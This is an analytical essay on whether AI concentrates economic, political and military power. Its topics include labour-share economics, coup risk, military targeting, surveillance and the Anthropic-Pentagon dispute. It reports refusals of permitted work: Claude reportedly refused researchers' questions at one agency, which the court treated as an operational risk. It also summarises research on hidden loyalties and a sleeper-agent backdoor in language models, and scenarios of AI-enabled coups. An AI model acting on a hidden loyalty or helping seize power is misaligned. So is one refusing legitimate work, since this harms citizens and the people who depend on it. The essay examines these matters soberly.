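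A company, or one of its employees, can easily change what a chatbot tells all its users. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was so crude, but they would have found it much harder to notice if Grok had slightly favoured one political party.

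Lazar adds that a company also governs its users when its model refuses requests, even if it does so for safety. This matters for persuasion because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, even if two rival campaigns had equal access to the best model, its maker could favour one by deciding which positions the model will argue for. They also see a chance that cheap persuasion will help small charities compete with richer rivals. The small open-weight model makes that more plausible, but it also means that companies can't stop a determined group from building its own persuader. Persuasion on request will therefore probably spread, while the few companies whose chatbots most people use keep control of the defaults.

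Governments can shape defaults too. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues, predicts that most people will go on reading little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. Nyhan and his colleagues worry more about states that control AI development and build their own version of events into the models. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Controlling what people can find out reduces a state's need to persuade them. China censored newspapers and search engines long before 2023, so AI has extended an existing power, as the amplifier argument predicts.

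### The Habermas Machine

The best counter-example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project that uses a language model to help people agree with one another. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions are legitimate when they could win agreement in free and equal discussion.

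People in a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a better one.

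The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements kept to the majority's position but included the minority's objections. The preference was modest, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Group members also never talked to each other, and Habermas would probably regard such talk as the main point of a discussion.

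Like the persuader in the 2025 study, the Habermas Machine writes several candidate texts and uses a second model to predict which one people will accept. But the persuader's operator chooses the conclusion beforehand, whereas the Habermas Machine starts from what the members think, and they can reject the result. These safeguards depend on who runs the machine. A town council could use it to find out what residents want done about a polluted river, but a mining company could use it to find the wording that gets the most residents to sign away their objections.

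It is also easier to find customers for persuasion than for helping voters agree. According to *Don't Panic Yet*, spending on the 2024 American elections exceeded $15 billion, and nobody has a comparable budget for building agreement.

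## Does AI concentrate economic power?

Money pays for election adverts, fishing fleets and data centres, so AI's effect on people's power over one another depends partly on who gets richer from it. AI could concentrate wealth in three ways. Few companies can afford to develop the best models. Some of those companies depend on larger ones for their chips and data centres. And if AI can do people's work, workers can no longer win better pay by threatening to leave. Most of the evidence is American, because most of the leading companies are American and the United States publishes detailed quarterly figures.

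### What it costs to stay in the race

Developing a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many customers it has. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $50 a year to run for each customer. A company with 100 million customers spends $150 on each of them in the first year, while a company with 10 million spends $1,050. The smaller company can't match the larger one's prices without losing a lot of money. If competition between several companies pushes the price down towards $50, none of them recovers the $10 billion. Markets like this usually end up with only a few sellers.

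Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It still made a small operating loss that quarter, and it has committed to $900.9 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. In October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. At that rate, the commitments equal about eleven years of revenue.

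The same company is also evidence that newcomers can enter the market. Its revenue in 2023 was $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But it grew with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so the biggest technology companies shared in its rise more than they lost business to it.

Those companies are spending more than any developer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta put over $210 billion into buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend up to $740 billion over the full year, as *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports. That is about a quarter of what the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2025. Most of the growth in spending is for AI,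 though some of the total is not.

Spending this much is risky even for them. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, says that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over. The four companies' shares lost nearly $900 billion after they published these results. Bank of America still thinks the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to the Italian news site LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

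If AI companies build too much computing capacity, their customers may benefit more than their shareholders. American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed. Several of them went bankrupt, and internet users had cheap bandwidth for years afterwards.

### Landlords, shareholders and rivals

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $269 billion on computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also resell Anthropic's models and develop their own. Google and Microsoft agreed to buy more of its shares in November, along with Nvidia, Broadcom and other chip companies. A supplier that also owns your shares, sells your products and competes with you has a good deal of power over you in Lazar's sense, because it can change your options without threatening anyone. It could,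 for example, give its own models the newest chips first.

Anthropic has tried to limit this by signing contracts with at least eight suppliers, since a supplier has less leverage over a customer who can switch. There are fewer alternatives further up the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the great majority of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest layers.

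Control can also stay concentrated after ownership spreads. Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, the seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to vote it. Mint reports that each founder could sell or give away up to 98 percent of their stock and keep their say in that decision. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and keeping those pledges wouldn't reduce their power within the company. A separate trust would act as a check on them by electing most of the board.

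In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point to another kind of concentration, in privately held companies that ordinary savers can't invest in. They say these companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. Their point has weakened a little since SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres, sold shares to the public in June and Anthropic planned to follow in November. But 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, so a stock market listing doesn't do much for them.

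### What more machines do to workers' share

The effect of AI on workers depends largely on how easily it can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which is higher when firms replace workers more readily. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 8 percent more equipment per worker, *s* is 0.8.

Call the amount of capital (machines, software and buildings) *K* and the amount of labour *L*. In the standard formula, when *K/L* grows by some multiple, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes by this factor:

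(K/L)^((s−1)/s)

Suppose capital starts with 40 percent of all income and labour with 60, a ratio of 0.667, and capital per worker then grows fourfold. If *s* is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, and the ratio is multiplied by 4^0.2, or 1.32. It rises to 0.88, which gives capital 47 percent of income. If *s* is 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, and the ratio is multiplied by 4^−0.25, or 0.71. It falls to 0.47, which gives capital 32 percent.

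This is because each additional machine is less useful when there are fewer people to work with it, so it earns its owner less. If the number of machines per worker quadruples and *s* is 0.8, the income from each machine, measured against the wage, falls to less than a fifth of what it was, and the machines earn less in total. If *s* is 1.25, the income from each machine falls only to about a third, and the total rises.

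The table adds what happens to average pay in the same model.

| *s* | Capital's share after a fourfold rise in capital per worker | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21% | +99% |
| 0.8 | 32% | +86% |
| 1.0 | 40% | +74% |
| 1.25 | 47% | +62% |
| 2.0 | 57% | +40% |

Pay rises in every row, so workers can lose part of their share while getting richer. People who argue about AI and wages often confuse a falling share with falling pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy with AI, workers and ordinary equipment. In that model, more AI reduces labour's share as soon as *s* passes 1, but it reduces wages only when *s* is above about 3.

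The formula leaves out two things that could make matters worse for workers. It treats AI as more machines, but AI may also take over tasks that only people used to do, which can shrink labour's share even when *s* is below 1. It also assumes that firms pay workers what an additional worker adds to output. But pay depends on bargaining too, and an employer who can plausibly threaten to replace staff may be able to hold down wages before buying any software.

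### How easily AI replaces people

Most researchers put *s* below 1 for ordinary machinery. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and notes that this estimate doesn't cover AI. Trammell and Patel mention a review of 2,419 estimates that reached a similar conclusion about the American economy.

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, gives the most direct estimate for AI. It counts AI chips as a separate kind of capital, adjusts their prices for quality, and estimates the value of *s* that best fits American data on wages and investment. The result is about 0.89 between AI and the combination of skilled workers and their equipment, which would make AI more of a complement to them than a replacement. In the simple formula above, an *s* of 0.89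 would lower capital's share from 40 to 36 percent.

This estimate is a weak guide to the future. AI made up only about 2.4 percent of the weight of all inputs in the model, and the data on AI capital end in 2024, before companies could hand long jobs to agents. An estimate based on chatbots and recommendation software may not hold for a system that does a week's work alone.

Trammell and Patel think *s*, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, won't stay below 1. They argue that hammers lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them, but robots that can build and run other robots don't need workers. Once labour stopped being a bottleneck, *s* would rise above 1, and more capital would keep raising its owners' share of income until they received nearly all of it. Trammell and Patel think only a highly progressive global tax on capital could then stop inequality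 from becoming extreme.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that *s*, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, might rise above 1, but not that capital would therefore end up with nearly all income. Capital's share can rise and then settle at 50 or 70 percent. For it to approach 100, either people must have no advantage left in any task, or capital must keep growing without limit. He doubts that capital would grow that way, because machines wear out, land and energy are scarce, and fast progress makes older chips obsolete.

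The formula supports Albrecht at moderate values of *s*. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 90 percent, capital per worker would have to grow about 450,000-fold if *s* is 1.25, but only 180-fold if *s* is 2. Nobody knows which value will describe AI in ten years, so a confident forecast in either direction rests on a guess about *s*. Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as they still need machines to work with, which makes such a tax hard to time.

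### The shrinking share of American workers

Workers' share of American business output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). On a broader measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

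The government revises these figures. In September it put the second-quarter share at 52.8 percent, lower than the new "record", but the updated index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that statisticians have since raised it to about 53.4 percent. The third-quarter figure could change too.

Most of the long decline in workers' share happened before today's AI. The share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5 percent since 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). The usual explanations include weaker unions and factories moving abroad. In *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains largely to older automation and to firms hiring less after the pandemic. He thinks AI has so far brought only more concentration among large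 firms. In the 1990s the gains from cheaper software soon spread through the economy and wages then rose, but Daco thinks workers' share could fall below 50 percent this time if the gains stay with a limited number of firms.

Tariffs also distort the official labour share. Customs duties raise the price of imported products, but the money goes to the government rather than to workers or owners. The official measure still counts it as part of output, so higher tariffs make workers' share look smaller. The economist Joel Prakken removed these taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) and found that the share hasn't fallen since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He had expected AI agents to lower it and says they haven't yet.

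But his data stop at the first quarter of 2026, and the official share has since fallen by about another percentage point. Oil-driven inflation could explain some of that, because prices tend to rise before wages. Until somebody repeats his correction with newer figures, the fall is weak evidence that AI is taking income from workers.

### Young workers' jobs

The clearest sign that AI is replacing people is among the youngest workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used American payroll records to compare jobs where AI could do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with jobs where it could not. In 2025 they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to the others. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment in this group 19 percent below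 that of its peers.

Critics suspect other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and the slump in their hiring began before most firms used chatbots. The Stanford researchers tried to rule these out by comparing jobs within the same firm. If a company cuts back because borrowing is expensive, it should cut jobs exposed to AI and other jobs alike. The test is good but imperfect, since a company short of money may stop new software projects first and keep its receptionists.

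Other researchers have found little harm. Philippe Aghion and his colleagues reported in 2025 that firms that adopted AI later employed more people, even in jobs that AI seemed likely to replace. But growing firms may be more inclined to adopt AI, and adopters could be taking customers from rivals that then lay people off. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied about 25,000 Danish workers and found that chatbots had almost no effect on hours or pay by 2024.

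Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. American layoffs show no sign of this so far, and were steady at 1.6 million in September 2026. The figures for young workers fit a slower process, in which firms keep their staff but stop replacing juniors who leave. This matters for bargaining power because people who were never hired can't strike.

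### Cheap models and better novices

People who buy AI have so far benefited much more than the companies' spending would suggest. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to Stanford's AI Index. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI chips also fell, by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024.

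Open-weight models are one reason prices fall. Once a developer publishes a model, any company with the hardware can offer it, so nobody can charge much more than the running cost. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Test scores may understate the gap in reliability on real work, but a customer who can wait a few months has a cheap alternative.

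A short lag also makes it harder to pay for the next model. The developer of the $10 billion model must earn about $0.8 billion a month above running costs to recover its money during a twelve-month lead, and $3.3 billion a month during a three-month lead. Quick copying therefore protects customers from high prices but drives out developers without very rich backers. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, and Mint thinks these probably include rival labs training their own models on answers from Anthropic's. A company that publishes its weights to catch up may also stop once it has caught up.

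AI also seems to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers in some jobs. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support staff who received suggestions from an AI system. Staff solved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled improved most, while the best gained little, probably because the system had learned from the best workers' conversations. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals took about 40 percent less time to finish writing tasks with ChatGPT, and the gap between weaker and stronger writers shrank.

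AI can also widen the gap between businesses. In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, entrepreneurs who were already doing well profited from an AI adviser, while those who were struggling did worse with it, probably because advice helps people who can tell which parts of it to use.

Narrower gaps between workers don't necessarily leave workers as a group better off, either. Satellite navigation let almost anyone find their way around London, which helped new drivers but made the cab drivers who had spent years memorising the streets much easier to replace. If novices can perform as well as experts, an employer may cut the experts' pay to the novices' level.

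### When people share the gains

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology spreads its gains only if it makes workers more useful, for example by creating new tasks for them, and if workers have enough power to demand a share. In medieval England, much of the benefit of better mills and ploughs went to landowners and the Church. In 1191 the abbot of Bury St Edmunds made a local clergyman pull down a windmill because it would have taken business from the abbey's own mills.

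Acemoglu and Johnson's main case is the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen calculates that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. They think wages caught up later because railways and new industries needed more workers, and because those workers won the vote and formed unions. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machines would not hurt workers, but two years later he admitted in print that he had changed his mind, as Krugman recalls in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026).

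The dates fit the argument about power only loosely. Wages were already rising clearly in the 1840s, before most working men in the towns got the vote in 1867 and unions gained full legal standing in 1871. Acemoglu and Johnson can point to earlier pressure, such as mass petitions and the first effective factory law in 1833. Others blame the slow early wage growth on war, fast population growth and expensive food, which would have held wages down even without machines.

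A deeper objection is that competition can spread gains to people with no bargaining power. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. The fall in the price of AI looks like another case. For example, a pensioner can use a free chatbot to understand a letter from the tax office without a union having to bargain for it.

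But the two arguments are partly about different people. Consumers gain from cheap AI whether or not they work, but a 25-year-old who can't find a first job as a programmer gains very little from a cheap chatbot that can program. If AI replaces labour on a large scale, Acemoglu and Johnson's second condition becomes much harder to meet, because workers would lose the power to withhold something others need. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about whole societies. Spreading the gains would then depend more on competition, which regulators may need to protect when a few companies own the data centres.

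### Barons with bond issues

Some writers think the technology companies have already become a new nobility. The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis, who popularised the word "technofeudalism" in a 2023 book, argues that platform owners now live on rents from everyone who has to use their platforms, much as lords lived on rents from peasants. In *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (spiked, 2026), the American columnist Joel Kotkin applies the idea to AI. He writes that the big companies are more powerful than any state apart from China, and compares them to the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta.

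He supports this by saying that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each "worth more" than Italy or Canada. This compares a company's market value with what a country produces in a year. Comparing yearly revenue with yearly output is fairer. According to LaC News24, seven of the largest American technology companies together took in $645 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.6 trillion a year, which is roughly Italy's yearly output. Even this comparison overstates the companies' size, because a country's output leaves out the cost of supplies that firms buy from each other, while company revenue includes it.

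The critic Evgeny Morozov argued in 2022 that the feudal label doesn't fit because these firms still invest and compete like capitalists. The 2026 figures support him. Feudal lords hardly needed to improve the land they lived off, but Amazon, Google and Meta are spending more than their businesses earn, and five big technology companies borrowed $218 billion on the bond market in nine months, as firms might if they feared losing to competitors.

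The "feudal" argument is stronger when applied to personal fortunes. In January Amodei wrote about a level of wealth concentration that "will break society", and Fortune reported that he compared Elon Musk, then worth nearly $700 billion, with John D. Rockefeller at his richest. Musk's fortune was equal to a little over 2 percent of annual US economic output. Most of it came from electric cars and rockets, so it is evidence of how much one person can own, but only partly evidence of what AI does.

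Money from AI now goes to opposing sides in politics. When Kotkin wrote, employees of leading AI companies had given $2 million to Democrats that year, almost ten times what they gave Republicans, but that is tiny next to the more than $15 billion spent on the 2024 US elections. Bigger sums come through political action committees that can spend without limit. Leading the Future, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Both sides are rich, so the public gets a debate among companies about their own regulation. Still, the money hasn't protected them from voters. The Business Times reported that AI shares fell sharply in early November because investors expected politicians to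 keep their promises of tougher rules for data centres.

### Which way the measures point

| Measure | Latest figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | Up to $740 billion in 2026 | Concentration, unless they overbuild |
| Votes at Anthropic | Seven founders with 50.1 percent, as planned | Concentration |
| American labour share | 53.0 percent, a record low | Concentration, mostly from older causes |
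| Jobs of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations | 19 percent below peers | Weaker bargaining power, cause disputed |
| Estimated *s* for AI and skilled work | 0.89, from data up to 2024 | A larger share for labour |
| Price of a given level of AI | Down more than 99 percent in two years | Spread |
| Lag of open-weight models | About three months in 2025 | Spread |
| Gains within a job | Often largest for weaker workers | Smaller gaps in pay, perhaps lower pay for experts |

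The measures in the table that suggest economic power is spreading are about who can use AI, and most of those that suggest it is concentrating are about who owns it. Both trends can continue for years, because cheap access brings in the customers who make the owners rich.

How much ownership matters depends on *s*. The richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of the world's wealth. If capital gets 40 percent of all income and they earn in proportion to what they own, they receive 30 percent of all income as owners. After the fourfold rise in capital per worker, their share becomes 35 percent if *s* is 1.25 and 24 percent if *s* is 0.8. So the same data centres, with the same owners, could reduce or increase global inequality. The best current estimate of *s* is below 1, which favours workers, but the companies building the data centres are trying to develop AI that would raise it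 above 1.

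## Does AI concentrate the power to use force, or spread it?

Owning data centres gives people power only as long as somebody protects their property. Governments do that with police, courts and, as a last resort, soldiers. Every government has needed large numbers of armed people to follow its orders, and those people have sometimes refused.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out before they could vote. Many soldiers hung back, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and it ended about six hours after it began. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

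Soldiers can check a ruler's power by refusing orders, but this often fails. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army jailed him, and other commanders obeyed. Still, rulers have to consider that people might refuse. Amodei argues that today's autocracies can be only as cruel as the people carrying out their orders are willing to be, and that AI could remove this limit.

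### A coup without supporters

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could concentrate the power to use force. They consider what one person or a small group could do with AI that outperforms people at most work, and they think even established democracies would be at risk. People who plan a coup today need some armed units to seize the capital and the rest to stand aside, so they have to recruit supporters, any of whom might report them.

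Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. If obedient machines replace 15 of the commanders, the chance that the other five all go along is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Plotters would therefore gain a lot from AI even if it replaced only some of the commanders.

In Davidson and his colleagues' simplest scenario, a president replaces soldiers, police officers and officials with AI systems, one job at a time. Each replacement may have a good reason, such as keeping soldiers out of danger. But if the systems obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command, the president ends up with a workforce that never refuses an order. This could happen even if nobody initially planned a coup.

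Developers could also build a hidden loyalty into AI systems. A company's leader might train systems that pass every safety test but act in his favor at the decisive moment. If armies used those systems, and the systems also helped design the next generation, the loyalty could spread without anyone else noticing.

There is some evidence that an AI model could be given a hidden loyalty. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write safe code when told the year was 2023, and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a later exercise, though, three out of four teams found a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's inner workings and training data. So outside auditors may be able to find a hidden loyalty, but only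 if the company gives them that access.

In the remaining scenario, a few people in a company or government keep the best AI systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, break into computers, plan strategy or persuade the public. By the time others catch up, the group already has enough power to take over.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also call for independent audits and for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. An AI that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better check than soldiers, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. So AI doesn't have to make coups easier, but somebody has to train it to refuse, and the people best placed to do that are often the ones it would restrain.

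The argument's main weakness is that it depends on machines that armies don't yet have. People still have to fuel, repair and guard the robots, and they could refuse too. The plotters would also have to trust the AI completely, because they would no longer have enough human supporters to take power back if it turned on them.

### Amodei's ranking

In January, Amodei ranked the groups he thinks most likely to use AI to seize power, considering both what they could do and what they might want.

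| Rank | Group | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | China is second only to the United States in AI, and the party already runs a high-tech surveillance state |
| 2 | Democracies that are competitive in AI | They need these tools for defence, but a government could use them to get round the usual checks on its power |
| 3 | Other autocracies with large data centres | They don't have the best models, but could seize the data centres on their territory |
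| 4 | AI companies | They have the best models and daily contact with millions of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, worries about four tools in particular: fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that gives leaders strategic advice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks democracies must never use mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder to judge, because democracies may need them for defence. He fears there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

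Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* suggests that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Amodei's ranking also puts a lot of weight on whether a government is autocratic. Autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, but a government can be brutal at home and cautious abroad, or the reverse. Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI.

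Mowshowitz also finds it "curious" that AI companies come last, and thinks Amodei's position limits what he can say. Amodei admitted that including them was awkward for him. Fortune reported that in February he told a podcast he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power that a few company leaders had gained almost by accident. But Davidson and his colleagues' scenarios suggest that the order should depend on the route. A president is the most obvious threat if machines replace soldiers, but the companies that train the models can most easily give them hidden loyalties, and they also have each new system before anyone else.

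Amodei's distinction between home and abroad is also hard to maintain. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, though he warns that governments could turn such tools on their own citizens. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's partner Palantir, an American data company, helps US immigration officers find migrants. This doesn't break Amodei's rules, but it shows how closely a supplier of intelligence agencies can work with police at home.

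### What armies have confirmed

Armies already use AI to help choose targets. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The strikes hit more than 85 targets, and she said people had checked every suggestion the AI made.

Israel's military wrote on its website in November 2023 that a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", helped it produce targets quickly. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, had said that officers used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. The number of targets officers could find had therefore limited how much the air force could bomb. This is good evidence for the amplifier argument, since the military could pursue the same goals much faster.

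The claims about a second Israeli system, Lavender, are more serious and less certain. Six unnamed intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked each target independently.

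Press reports also link Claude to two American operations in 2026. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a summary of Al Jazeera and Reuters reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, says the military reportedly used it in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. CNBC reported, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. These are press claims, not official statements, and "used in an operation" could mean anything from summarising documents to suggesting targets, so they are weak evidence that a chatbot has helped decide whom to attack.

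American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on them, updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves officials to decide what is appropriate, and 20 seconds per target could arguably count.

### The cost of watching everyone

Governments also use AI for surveillance, where the savings on staff are easier to calculate. The Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Suppose a government today wants to read everything that 50 million people write, and each writes 800 words a day. A person who reads for eight hours at 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need about 333,000 readers. A model about as good as the first ChatGPT could read it all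 for less than $4,000 a day, at the 2024 price of 7 cents per million tokens.

The government would still have to obtain the messages, which encryption makes harder, and then deal with the results. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a hundred, it would flag 500,000 innocent people. A government that cared about accuracy would need a great many investigators to check them, though one that only wanted people to be afraid might not mind the mistakes.

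In Xinjiang, the region of western China where the state has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale, AI has widened repression but has not yet made it possible for a few people to run it. According to Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. But the region also advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a year, because it needed people to carry out the questioning, arrests and guarding.

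The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in 2023 that Chinese local governments outside Xinjiang bought more facial-recognition AI after protests, and that places with more of it later had fewer protests. Rulers who can prevent a crowd from gathering don't have to rely on soldiers being willing to fire on it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about whether a supplier may refuse some military uses of its product. Anthropic had a military contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude ran on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the defence secretary, Pete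 Hegseth, told the company to drop these limits, and it refused.

On 3 March, four days after announcing the decision, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The United States normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars of business, though no court has checked that figure.

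Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, threw out one of them. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

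*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains the appeals court's reasoning. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and gave the government the benefit of the doubt because national security was involved. They noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law doesn't require a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought it does.

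The evidence of danger was fairly thin. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had fixed the refusals. The court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

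Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again on 13 October, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and wrote that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons later. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing because it saw no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought it would probably agree to hear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

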